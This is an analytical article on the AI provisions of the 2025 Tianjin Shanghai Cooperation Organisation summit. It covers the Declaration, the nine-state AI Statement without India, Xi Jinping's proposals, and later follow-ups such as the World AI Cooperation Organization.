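# Artificial intelligence at the 2025 Tianjin summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation: the declaration and Xi Jinping's proposals

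## The organisation, the summit and how to read its documents

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is an intergovernmental body of ten Eurasian states: Belarus, China, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Their leaders meet once a year as the Council of Heads of State, its highest body. On 1 September 2025, in Tianjin, China, all ten signed the Tianjin Declaration, a long political document on matters including terrorism and tourism. A few of its paragraphs concern artificial intelligence, and in one of them the members state that all countries have equal rights to develop and use it. The leaders also issued a separate AI Statement that day, and China's president, Xi Jinping, presented a proposal for reforming international institutions, which he named the Global Governance Initiative. These documents have different authors and carry different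 weight.

### From border talks to ten members

China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan formed the "Shanghai Five" in 1996 to manage border disputes, according to *China Showcases Global Ambitions at Shanghai Cooperation Organization Summit* (2025), from the Washington research institute CSIS. They agreed in April 1996 to build military confidence along their borders and in April 1997 to reduce their forces there. Uzbekistan joined them in 2001 to found the SCO. In 2002 the six states signed the *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, a treaty that came into force in September 2003. Its aims already went well beyond borders to include a common fight against terrorism, separatism and extremism, cooperation in trade, energy and science, and a new international political and economic order.

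Membership then did not change for sixteen years. India and Pakistan joined in June 2017, Iran in July 2023 and Belarus in July 2024, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia.

The Tianjin summit ran from 31 August to 1 September 2025. Every member sent its president or prime minister; the SCO (2025) lists eight presidents, along with Narendra Modi for India and Shehbaz Sharif for Pakistan. After the Council met, there was a wider session, the SCO Plus meeting, with leaders from Mongolia, Turkey, Egypt, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and other countries, and the heads of the UN and several regional organisations. With more than 20 heads of state and government, it was the largest SCO summit up to then, according to the Polish institute PISM's *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation Summit in China Consolidates the Anti-West Bloc*. Xi presented his Global Governance Initiative to the wider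 session, but only the ten members' leaders signed the Declaration.

### Consensus, and the ways around it

Under Article 16 of the SCO Charter, the organisation's bodies decide by consensus without a vote, and a decision stands if no member objects during consultations. The exception is that the members can suspend or expel a state without its consent. A member may therefore let a decision pass without strongly supporting it. The members amended the Charter in September 2026, but the changes that the Belarusian news agency BelTA lists in *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026) do not affect this rule: two new permanent bodies, a single "SCO Partner" status for friendly states, and official standing for English.

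According to a history by the Pakistani website IPD, the rule has constrained the organisation much more since the enlargements, because every newcomer has come from outside the original Central Asian core. CSIS likewise holds that the members' diversity often limits what the organisation can do. The members' differences are visible in the Declaration. India and Pakistan fought a brief armed conflict in May 2025, after gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. In the official Russian text, the SCO's *Тяньцзиньская декларация Совета глав государств-членов Шанхайской организации сотрудничества* (2025), the members condemn the Pahalgam attack in one sentence and two attacks in Pakistan in the next, without naming a culprit for any of the three. Another sentence includes both a Chinese slogan, the "community of common destiny", and an Indian one, "One Earth. One Family.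 One Future", so each government got its own phrase but had to accept the other's.

A state that cannot accept a passage need not block the whole document. Under Article 16 it can have its own view entered in the minutes. It can also stay out of a cooperation project while the others go ahead, and join later. Declarations can achieve a similar effect by changing the subject of a sentence. Most sentences in the SCO's Tianjin text begin with "the member states", meaning all ten. The sentence supporting China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure building abroad, begins with a list of eight countries that does not include India. On a proposed SCO Development Bank, the subject is "interested member states", which are not listed. The opening of the AI Statement, in the SCO's *Заявление Совета глав государств-членов Шанхайской организации сотрудничества о дальнейшем углублении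 международного сотрудничества*, also lists countries, naming nine members but not India.

Commentators usually treat summit declarations as political texts that create no legal duties, but the Charter supports this only indirectly. Under Article 17, members carry out the decisions of SCO bodies through their own national procedures, and Article 2 commits them to fulfil in good faith their obligations under the Charter and other SCO texts. An SCO text can therefore create duties, and its form is the best guide to whether it does. *SCO leaders adopt number of key documents following Tianjin Summit* (2025), by the Kyrgyz news agency Kabar, lists the Declaration separately from seven formal decisions, two agreements among the member states and eight thematic statements, including the AI Statement. The leaders "declare" certain things at the start of the Declaration, and their names appear at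 the end. It has no closing clauses on entry into force or disputes, and most of its verbs express a view or an intention. It is safe to infer from these features that the Declaration creates no legal duties.

### Noted, welcomed, supported, adopted

Much of a declaration's meaning depends on its verbs, which diplomats rank by strength according to custom. This matters for AI because several of the Tianjin AI proposals received only the weakest verbs. The examples below come from the SCO's Tianjin text, outside its AI paragraphs.

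| Verb | Example | What the members accept |
|---|---|---|
| Noted | A proposal for a centre for strategic studies in security | That somebody has made the proposal |
| Welcomed | The results of a conference on preserving glaciers, held in Dushanbe in May 2025 | That something already done was good |
| Supported | The holding of a regional climate summit in Kazakhstan in 2026 | Political backing for a future step, with no pledge of money |
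| Adopted | The SCO Development Strategy until 2035 | The document, as their own |

The difference between similar verbs can be slight. New Delhi hosted two SCO gatherings in the spring of 2025, a start-up forum and a think-tank forum. The members "welcomed" the results of the first but only "noted" the holding of the second, and an English version in Rediff's *SCO Declaration condemns Pahalgam attack* uses the same verbs. This single case is weak evidence of a deliberate distinction, since the drafters may have chosen the verbs out of habit. The English verbs are also translations, which adds some uncertainty, because Russian and Chinese were the SCO's only official languages in 2025.

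A signed agreement is a stronger form than any in the table. In Tianjin the members signed agreements on a Universal Centre for countering security threats and on an Anti-Drug Centre. In the part of the Declaration that covers these agreements, they only noted the proposal for a security studies centre. A year later the Charter amendments made the Universal Centre and the Anti-Drug Centre permanent SCO bodies.

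A proposal that the members only noted may still go ahead, however. In July 2024, in the SCO's *Astana Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2024), the members noted Kazakhstan's proposal for a UN regional centre for sustainable development in Almaty. By the time of the Tianjin text, the centre was operating, and the members noted its activity. The verb "noted" shows how far the group was willing to go at the time, but it is a poor guide to what the proposer will do next, with or without the group.

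### AI in SCO papers before Tianjin

The SCO's first detailed paper on AI, *Программа сотрудничества между уполномоченными органами государств-членов Шанхайской организации сотрудничества*, is a programme of cooperation between government departments. It is dated 16 September 2022, three years before the Tianjin summit, in Samarkand, where that year's summit met. It has signature blocks for the science or innovation ministries of eight states, including India. Iran and Belarus had not yet joined the organisation. The list of summit papers from the President of Uzbekistan (2022) places the programme among the documents that officials signed at the event, not among the Council's resolutions and statements, so the commitment came from ministries, one level below the leaders.

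The aim of the programme is joint research on AI and its wide use, for prosperity and economic growth but also for national security and law enforcement. The ministries agreed to cooperate on:

- research into algorithms and mathematical methods, and the development of software
- start-ups, investment and the training of specialists
- online platforms for collecting and storing data on which to train and test AI systems
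- better access to hardware and better data
- the exchange of experience on legal and ethical rules for dealings between people and AI

The list of principles begins with the protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms, and also includes conformity with each member's national law. Very little of this is firm, because the programme has no budget or deadlines and every joint project needs a separate arrangement among the parties that want it. An SCO working group on science and technology was to write a "roadmap" with the concrete measures.

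The leaders themselves took up AI before that roadmap appeared, in the Astana Declaration of 4 July 2024. In its one short paragraph on the subject, the members attach "great importance" to developing and applying AI and say they are ready to work together against its risks to make the technology safer and more accountable, reliable and fair. The paragraph does not mention the rights of states, the 2022 programme or the United Nations. Elsewhere in the declaration, the members call for "equal rights for all countries to regulate the Internet" and affirm each state's sovereign right to govern it within its own national segment, an idea known as cyber sovereignty. The SCO was therefore using the language of equal rights for the internet a year before the leaders extended it to AI.

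The roadmap followed on 12 June 2025, two years and nine months after the programme. The date and place, Chengdu in south-western China, match a meeting of the members' science ministers. In Tianjin the leaders called for the roadmap to be carried out, but its contents are unclear. Searches in Russian turn up no text of the Chengdu Roadmap, though there may be one in Chinese. China Daily's *SCO ministers reaffirm sci-tech cooperation in Chengdu* (2025) covers the speech of the Chinese minister, Yin Hejun, and a discussion of national policies. Xinhua's *SCO members discuss sci-tech cooperation* (2025) adds that the ministers reviewed the organisation's innovation plans. Neither mentions an AI roadmap. Oleg Kopylov, an SCO deputy secretary-general, told China Daily (2025) that the members had adopted a plan for cooperation on AI, without describing any measures in it. The 2022 programme required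 the roadmap to list specific practical activities. Whether it does so, and who would pay for the activities, is unknown, which makes the leaders' call hard to assess.

The other document behind the Tianjin paragraphs is a UN General Assembly resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024 from a draft that China had sponsored. It encourages states to help developing countries acquire the skills, knowledge and infrastructure to use AI, but like most General Assembly resolutions it is not binding. The SCO members cite it by title in the Tianjin Declaration, in the same sentence as the claim to equal rights. They could easily agree to cite it, since none of them had forced a vote on it in New York. India therefore signed a declaration that cites a text of Chinese origin.

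### What a text, a speech and later conduct can show

The proposed SCO Development Bank is unrelated to AI, but it helps in comparing the kinds of evidence. According to CSIS, China had wanted such a bank for more than a decade and Russia had blocked it. Anything Chinese leaders said in its favour during those years was evidence only of what China wanted. The same limit applies to a speech that other governments applaud, because they can praise a proposal without agreeing to fund it.

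The bank entered the negotiated text in Tianjin, where the Declaration recorded that the "interested" members had decided to establish it. This is better evidence, because any of the ten governments could have objected to a sentence in the Declaration. But it shows only what every signatory would accept, and the wording did not require any particular state to count itself as interested. The finished text also doesn't show which governments pushed for a sentence and which just let it pass.

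The Times of Central Asia's *SCO Summit Delivers Institutional Reform but Leaves Development Bank Unsettled* (2026), reporting from the Bishkek summit of September 2026, found no founding agreement, commitment of capital or launch date for the bank. Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan had each offered to host the headquarters, so some members evidently still wanted the bank, and a year is not long for setting one up. Even so, the 2025 sentence had not established a bank.

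The best test of whether a text or a speech mattered is what governments do afterwards, though they may act for other reasons. The centre in Almaty was at work a year after the SCO's members had noted the proposal for it, but it is a UN centre, and Kazakhstan might well have got it anyway.

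## What the member states agreed on AI and the internet

The Tianjin Declaration's main passage on AI is four short paragraphs in Part IV, which also covers education, culture, health and sport. The paragraphs on the internet are in Part II, alongside terrorism, drug trafficking and arms control. This placement fits the content, since the ten members treated AI mostly as a means of development and the internet mostly as a matter of security and state authority.

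### Equal rights to develop and use AI

In the SCO's Russian text of the first AI paragraph, the member states draw on the UN capacity-building resolution of 2024 and stress that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. In the SCO's Chinese text, countries have these rights "according to" (根据) the resolution, which links the two more closely.

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) only partly supports the SCO members' claim, because it contains no such right. In the nearest passage, in the preamble, the Assembly emphasises that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing, deploying, decommissioning and using AI, while respecting intellectual property rights and promoting innovation. The SCO members presented this as an existing right rather than something that should happen,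 and they left out intellectual property.

It is also unclear what the right would entitle a country to. The Assembly followed its preamble with fifteen paragraphs on matters such as training, infrastructure, finance and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms", but nothing comparable follows the SCO sentence. Elsewhere in the Declaration, the members that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty claim an inalienable right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the members add that unilateral restrictions in that field violate international law. The AI paragraph includes no such statement, does not mention export controls, and does not require anyone to share chips, models or data. A paragraph in Part III opposes unilateral economic measures that break UN or World Trade Organization rules. A government could try to apply it to AI technology, but the leaders did not make that connection.

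Two months earlier, in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS had declared in a statement on AI governance that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI", whatever their stage of development. BRICS is a group of large developing countries that includes China, India, Iran and Russia, so four of the ten SCO members had already accepted the substance of the sentence.

### Accountability or controllability

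In the second paragraph, the members say they are ready to work together against the risks of AI to keep improving its safety, reliability, transparency, inclusiveness, trustworthiness and fairness. The two official languages differ on a seventh quality, which is accountability (подотчетности) in Russian and controllability (可控性) in Chinese.

Accountability means that some person or body must answer for what an AI system does, whereas controllability means that someone can direct or stop it. A government could tightly control a system yet answer to nobody for how it used it. Friends of Socialist China's *Tianjin Declaration advances roadmap for Shanghai Cooperation Organisation* reproduces an English translation with "controllability", while the Indian news site Storyboard18 reported "accountability" in *China calls for deeper AI collaboration at 2025 SCO Summit*. The Declaration has no clause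 on which language prevails, so there is no basis for calling one word correct. The difference may be deliberate or just loose drafting.

The Chinese paragraph also contains the phrase 以人为本、智能向善, roughly "people first, AI for good". The Russian lacks this phrase but ends with "for the good of all humanity", which may be a rough counterpart. The ideas in the Chinese phrase are not unique to China. In the 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly had already called for "human-centric" systems and endorsed "artificial intelligence for good for all". The verbs also differ slightly, as the members "will" guard against risks together in the Chinese text and are ready to do so in the Russian.

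The paragraph ends with a call to carry out the Chengdu Roadmap, the only practical measure on AI risk that all ten members agreed to.

### The Dushanbe centre and other proposals

The members then welcome a second UN resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 25 July 2025. Four SCO members (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) had submitted the draft with Turkmenistan, which is not a member. The five countries asked for help with training, open AI models, data and computing power in the draft, *Role of artificial intelligence in creating new opportunities for sustainable development* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The draft also "notes the initiative" for a regional AI centre in Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan.

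The UN General Assembly had not decided to establish the centre, although The Times of Central Asia reported that it was "to be established" and called it a central component of the resolution. The United States, a large contributor to the UN budget, opposed the centre as duplicative and declined to support the costs, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments, Civil Society Participation*.

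The SCO members went no further than the Assembly on the proposed centre. In the Chinese text, they note the initiative themselves. In the Russian text, they welcome a resolution in which the initiative "is noted", but take no position of their own on the centre.

The leaders also only noted several other proposals. Two are in Part III: one to use Alem.AI, an international AI centre in Kazakhstan, for introducing innovations, and one for an SCO programme on future technologies. The last AI paragraph adds proposals for an SCO mechanism for cooperation on AI and another for frontier technologies. A "mechanism" could be anything from an annual meeting of officials to a permanent body, and the leaders named neither its tasks nor its sponsor. *SCO Tianjin Summit puts tech, AI, and digital governance high on the agenda*, by the digital-policy project CADE, overstates what the ten member states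 accepted when it reports that the Declaration "supports" both the Dushanbe centre and the AI mechanism.

### Regulating the internet

The declaration uses firmer language about the internet. The members express concern about growing risks to information security and "categorically" oppose the militarisation of information and communication technologies, as well as threats to critical information infrastructure. They then repeat, almost unchanged, the Astana Declaration's call for equal rights to regulate the internet and its claim that each state has a sovereign right to govern its national segment.

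The second half of that sentence is shorter in the Chinese text, where countries have "cyber sovereignty" (网络主权). The Russian wording limits a state's right to its own segment of the network. The Chinese term has no explicit limit, so a government could more easily stretch it to cover, for example, data about its citizens on servers abroad. Nothing in the Declaration shows that the members intended this.

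The member states stress the UN's key role in countering threats in the information space. They support further work at the UN on universal norms for information security, on a voluntary basis, and call for efforts towards signing the UN Convention against Cybercrime.

None of these paragraphs mentions AI. The members claim a right to regulate the internet on the basis of sovereignty, while the right they claim over AI is to develop and use it. A country could have that right to AI and still accept international rules on how it builds AI systems.

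### The AI Statement, clause by clause

The separate AI Statement is more detailed. In the SCO's Russian text, the leaders of the nine states that it names, every member except India, set out seven intentions:

1. to support the central role of the UN in decisions on AI, and to welcome the two General Assembly resolutions, taking account of priorities and national rules
2. to welcome a Chinese plan for wider access to AI capacity-building, a related "Group of Friends", Russia's AI Journey conference and other members' initiatives
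3. to cooperate on AI infrastructure, link up their projects and promote cooperation in applying AI, on a voluntary basis
4. to train specialists, expand ties between universities, and exchange research results and teaching resources
5. to promote investment in AI, partly through the SCO Interbank Consortium, an association of members' banks, and to support projects with resources on a voluntary basis
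6. to develop a dialogue on AI that respects state sovereignty, bring strategies, regulations and technical standards closer together, and promote safe and responsible AI
7. to promote mutually beneficial ideas in global AI governance, and keep a balance between development and security in international regulation

The first intention goes well beyond the two resolutions it cites. In both, the Assembly supports a central UN role in "international development cooperation", which is narrower than decisions on AI in general. The nine also hedged with a reference to national rules. In the Russian text, this reference comes at the end of the clause and may apply only to the resolutions. The English translation in *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, puts it first, where it also qualifies the support for the UN. On that reading,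 a government could back the UN's role and still put its own law first.

The sixth intention is the only place where either text connects sovereignty with AI. It makes respect for sovereignty a condition for talks among governments. The nine did not claim a sovereign right to govern AI within their borders, whereas all ten claimed such a right over the internet. Common technical standards could make it easier to sell one country's AI systems in another, but the Statement names no standards and no body to write them. Geopolitechs' phrase "dialogue partner mechanism" can mislead because "dialogue partner" was also a formal SCO status for friendly states. The Russian text describes a dialogue among partners.

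On infrastructure and applications, the Statement makes participation voluntary and mentions no new institution, although China had been offering since May 2025 to build a centre for AI applications. At the Bishkek summit a year later, the leaders followed up on the infrastructure clause by adopting a concept for regional data centres and computing capacity, as CADE reported in *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security*.

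### India's absence

After its opening list, the AI Statement calls the nine "the member states", and its title presents it as a statement of the whole Council of Heads of State. A reader who skips the first sentence will easily attribute it to all ten. *China, other SCO members pledge to deepen global cooperation on AI* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported that "member states" would back the UN's central role but did not mention that India was missing.

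The Declaration, which Narendra Modi did sign, does not mention the AI Statement. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because the Declaration individually announces seven other statements by the leaders, on subjects from the Second World War to green industry. The summit accounts from the SCO secretariat and from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Chairs the 25th Meeting of the Council* (2025), also omit the AI Statement. This is weaker evidence, since each account gives a total of 24 documents but names only some of them.

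Searches in English and Russian found no statement from New Delhi or the SCO explaining India's absence. India is also missing from the Declaration's sentence on the Belt and Road, as Asia News Network noted in *Xi, Putin and Modi huddle in Tianjin as China pitches SCO unity*. But India still signed the Declaration, whereas it stayed out of the AI document altogether.

India had also recently changed its position on the strikes on Iran. In June 2025 it refused to back an SCO statement against Israeli strikes, but in Tianjin it signed a condemnation of Israeli and American strikes, as The Wire reported in *After June Rebuff, India Backs SCO Statement Condemning Israeli, US Strikes*. India's absence from one text therefore does not reliably predict what it will sign later.

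India is unlikely to have had a general objection to either sovereignty or a central UN role in AI governance. In July 2025 it joined the other BRICS leaders in declaring that global AI governance must respect sovereignty and operate under national regulatory frameworks and the UN Charter, with the UN "at its core". The BRICS statement does not show which clause of the SCO text, if any, was the obstacle.

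India did take part in some SCO cooperation on AI. The Tribune's *At Tianjing Summit, India other SCO member countries commit to collaborate on AI* (2025) correctly reported that India had joined the commitments in the Declaration. India was very probably also a party to two relevant statements among the seven that the Declaration announces, since both open with "the leaders of the member states" and no list of names.

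In the statement on science and innovation, the leaders plan AI research projects, joint laboratories and conferences, and pilot uses of AI in farming, energy, education and health care. The SCO's Russian and Chinese texts agree on this clause. Participation is voluntary, but the members' science ministers are to coordinate the work and review it regularly, which is more than the AI Statement provides. The statement on the digital economy never mentions AI. In its Russian text, the leaders promise to cooperate on digital infrastructure and on rules and standards for data security that take account of national interests.

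### "Sovereign and UN-centred"

The nine-state text is the source of most of the common summary of the Tianjin summit, which is that the SCO agreed on AI governance that respects sovereignty and centres on the UN.

| Subject | Declaration: ten states | AI Statement: nine states |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights to develop and use AI | Yes | No |
| The UN and AI | Cites one resolution and welcomes another | Central role in decisions on AI |
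| Sovereignty | Over the internet | As a basis for dialogue on AI |
| Rules and standards for AI | None | Closer alignment |
| Next step | Chengdu Roadmap | Voluntary projects and investment |

CADE combined the two subjects differently, referring to equal rights for all nations "in governing the internet and AI". The ten member states claimed equal rights to regulate the internet, but only to develop and use AI.

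The common summary has some support in Part I of the Declaration, where all ten members endorse a world order in which the UN has the central coordinating role and list respect for sovereignty among the foundations of international relations. These principles presumably apply to AI, but they are general and do not show that the members made a decision about it. India's support for both ideas in BRICS is better evidence that the ten governments could agree to apply them to AI, although they did not do so in the joint text from Tianjin.

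### What both texts leave out

Neither the AI paragraphs of the Declaration nor the AI Statement contains a budget or a deadline. The members promise to work against "risks" and list the qualities of good systems, but they name no specific dangers such as fraud, faked video, cyberattacks, biased decisions or lost jobs. The BRICS leaders had named all of these two months earlier, and had also called for independent audits and for ultimate human authority over AI systems. As BRICS members, China, India, Iran and Russia had already accepted more specific language than anything in the Tianjin texts.

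The Declaration also does not mention military AI. Its sentence against militarising information technology might cover some of it, since AI is arguably an information technology, but the sentence concerns information security and does not mention weapons that select their own targets. BRICS and the UN General Assembly had expressly limited their texts to non-military uses. The SCO members did not, so it is unclear whether their equal right to develop and use AI extends to armed forces.

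## What Xi Jinping proposed and what became of it

Xi gave two speeches in Tianjin on 1 September 2025, one to the Council of Heads of State and one to the SCO Plus meeting. In both he spoke only for China. AI was one item in a list in the first speech and the subject of one sentence in the second.

### The two speeches

Xi presented AI to the Council as a field of economic cooperation. The *Full text of Xi Jinping's speech at 25th Meeting of Council* (2025) lists it last of six areas in which he wanted the members to do more together, after energy, infrastructure, green industry, the digital economy, and science and technology. He then said China would give SCO members 2 billion yuan (about $280 million) in grants before the end of 2025 and lend another 10 billion yuan over three years to the banks in the SCO Interbank Consortium.

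Xi earmarked none of the 12 billion yuan for AI, so the sum doesn't show how much China planned to spend on AI in the region. Some of it could still go to AI, since the nine states in the AI Statement named the Consortium as a channel for AI investment. Xi also promised a doctoral programme for researchers in science and technology.

Xi proposed the Global Governance Initiative (GGI) and offered an AI application cooperation centre in the second speech. In the *Full text of Xi Jinping's speech at the 'Shanghai Cooperation Organization Plus'* (2025), the GGI comes near the start and the centre much later, in a paragraph of offers on trade, energy and satellite navigation. Xi said China was ready to build the centre "with all sides" and to share the benefits of progress in AI.

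Xi used firmer verbs for other projects in the same paragraph than for the AI centre. He said China "will establish" three platforms for cooperation in energy, green industry and the digital economy, and "will set up" three centres, for scientific and technological innovation, higher education, and vocational education. He set a target of 10 million kilowatts each of solar and wind power within five years. He gave no target, date, place or budget for the AI centre. Ticong (2025), in *Xi Jinping Uses SCO Stage to Push AI Cooperation, Challenge Western Dominance*, reported that Xi had stressed AI as the "cornerstone" of the SCO's next phase, but Xi said nothing like this in either speech.

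### The Global Governance Initiative

The GGI is a set of five principles for reforming international institutions:

1. **Sovereign equality.** Every country, whatever its size or wealth, should take part in global decisions and benefit from them, and developing countries should have more say.
2. **International rule of law.** All states should observe the UN Charter, and the same rules should apply to everyone. A few countries should not impose their own "house rules" on the rest.
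3. **Multilateralism.** Governments should settle world affairs together, with the UN in the key role, and oppose unilateral action.
4. **A people-centred approach.** Reform should benefit the people of every nation and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.
5. **Real action.** Governments should coordinate, commit resources and produce visible results.

None of the initiative's five principles mentions AI, but *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same day, does. Among the failings of existing institutions, the ministry lists gaps in the governance of new frontiers, namely AI, cyberspace and outer space. Under the principle of the rule of law, it says that states should write the rules for "emerging areas" on the basis of "extensive consensus". It also gives priority to fields where governance is urgently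 needed and scarce, and AI and cyberspace are among its six examples.

The ministry gave a view on who should write rules for AI, but it did not propose any rules or name any danger they should address. By the standard of "extensive consensus", rules written by a small group of rich countries would be illegitimate, however sensible they were. The same standard could delay rules that most governments want, because a reluctant state can always argue that the consensus is not yet extensive enough.

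China gave more detail in June 2026, when the State Council Information Office published *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper on the GGI. It places AI under the rule-of-law principle, calls for AI governance in a spirit of openness, shared outcomes and "equal rights", and backs a central role for the UN. Sovereignty appears in the passages on the internet, where "respecting cyber sovereignty" is the first of four principles, but not in those on AI. The ten SCO members had treated sovereignty in much the same way in the Tianjin Declaration.

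The white paper makes points about military AI that the SCO texts had left out. In it, China proposes that weapon systems should remain under human control at all times and that countries should prevent an AI arms race. The other nine SCO members did not sign these proposals.

### The AI application cooperation centre

Ticong also reported that Xi had "announced plans" for an AI centre at the summit, but China had unveiled the plan three months earlier, on 29 May 2025, at a China-SCO forum on AI cooperation, also in Tianjin. According to Xinhua's *China invites SCO member states to jointly build AI application center* (2025), the plan's goals included training, closer industrial cooperation and better cooperation on open-source services, meaning software and models that anyone may use and adapt.

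The city government and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, hosted the forum. The Tianjin Municipal Government's *China proposes multiple initiatives at SCO AI forum* (2025) describes four proposals China made there, on policy communication, joint technology work, practical applications and security. Participants were also to build shared datasets and text collections for training language models, which could help countries whose languages have little digital text. It is unclear how much of this became part of the centre's work.

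The other centres in Xi's speech opened within days. On 2 September, the day after the summit, Chinese institutions inaugurated the higher and vocational education centres at a ceremony in Tianjin. The president of the university leading the preparations spoke there, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *China-SCO Higher Education Cooperation Center launched in Xi'an* (2025). The science and technology centre opened on 4 September in Qingdao, a port in eastern China. China Daily (2025) called it a significant outcome of the summit, but to open three days after its announcement, it must have been in preparation well before.

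China Daily's *China-SCO Sci-Tech Innovation Cooperation Center unveiled in Qingdao* (2025) reports that the centre opened with ten international projects in fields such as biomedicine, advanced manufacturing and farming. The centre also plans joint laboratories, a platform for transferring technology across borders and help with intellectual property. It will choose further joint projects from priority areas that include AI, so it may do some of the work that a reader would expect of the AI centre. These plans date from the opening day and are not evidence of results.

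The next sign of the AI centre came nine months after the summit. On 2 June 2026 the SCO's secretary-general, Nurlan Yermekbayev, met Pan Jingyu, whom the SCO (2026) described as director of the "China-SCO Center for Cooperation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence". Yermekbayev praised China's decision to establish the centre. Its name differs slightly from the one Xi used, but it is very probably the same project.

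In the white paper of the same month, the State Council Information Office listed the three platforms and three centres that China had announced in Tianjin. It left out the AI centre, perhaps because China had announced it earlier.

Xi returned to the project in Bishkek on 1 September 2026, a year after his Tianjin speeches. "We will develop an international AI application cooperation center with fellow SCO countries," he told the Council, according to the *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at 26th Meeting* (2026). In English, "develop" could mean building the centre from scratch or expanding an existing one. The second is possible because a director has been appointed, but Xi did not mention anything the centre had done. In the same paragraph he promised a port cooperation centre in Tianjin, without giving a location for the AI centre.

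At the wider session that day, he asked countries in general terms to "bridge the digital and AI divides" but did not mention the centre (*Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at SCO Plus meeting*, 2026).

The centre's location and budget are therefore unclear, as is whether it has opened. Progress may have been slower because China offered to build this centre jointly, which takes negotiation, whereas it could open the Qingdao centre by itself. Another possible reason is that China had by then found a larger initiative through which to pursue the same aims.

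### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it on 26 July 2025, five weeks before the Tianjin summit. Xi took up the proposal on 1 November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. He hoped the organisation would help countries cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

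Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The agreement covers both cooperation and governance. Its declared aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the organisation's functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source development.

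Nine of the ten SCO members have signed. The foreign ministry names China, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia among the first signatories, and the RCC adds Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Iran signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). India does not appear in any of these accounts, though none gives a complete list. The nine are the same states that the AI Statement had named in Tianjin.

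India had meanwhile joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on supply chains for AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to it, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. Joining Pax Silica does not rule out joining WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister who signed for Kazakhstan in Washington, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later.

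WAICO is also somewhat at odds with the GGI. In the concept paper, China's foreign ministry had said that reform did not mean creating "another framework outside the current international system". An independent organisation based in Shanghai, with far fewer members than the UN, looks rather like such a framework. But the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. WAICO has hardly begun its work, so it is too early to tell whether it will support the UN's work on AI or compete with it.

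The agreement founding the organisation must also be ratified. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved it on 6 November 2026. That made China the first country to ratify it, as Brasil de Fato reported in *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). By then WAICO had 38 founding members and was still preparing for full operation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Even so, it had a signed agreement and a known seat within 16 months of Li's proposal, while China has made less information public about the SCO centre.

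### Wider access or dependence

When China unveiled the centre's plan at the May 2025 forum, Huang Ru, an NDRC official, argued that cooperation on AI would enliven the SCO's economies and help bridge the global digital divide, the gap between countries that have modern technology and those that lack it. Some members want what China is offering. When Iran joined WAICO, its ambassador said the country wanted to take part in research, applications and the writing of international rules, according to Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Iran Joins the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

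The argument is strongest on open models, which a company publishes for others to download, run and alter. Ng and Chan report that developing countries often find Chinese open models cheaper than American models, most of which are closed. A ministry in Dushanbe could run such a model and adapt it to Tajik without asking the developer, but it would still need the machines to run it on. An action plan that the NDRC and other departments issued in July 2026 includes better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

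The commitments behind the offer are modest. In Shanghai that month, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings. Spread over more than a hundred developing countries, that is fewer than ten training places per country each year. Chatham House, in *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), saw a similar tension between global ambition and financial restraint in the GGI white paper.

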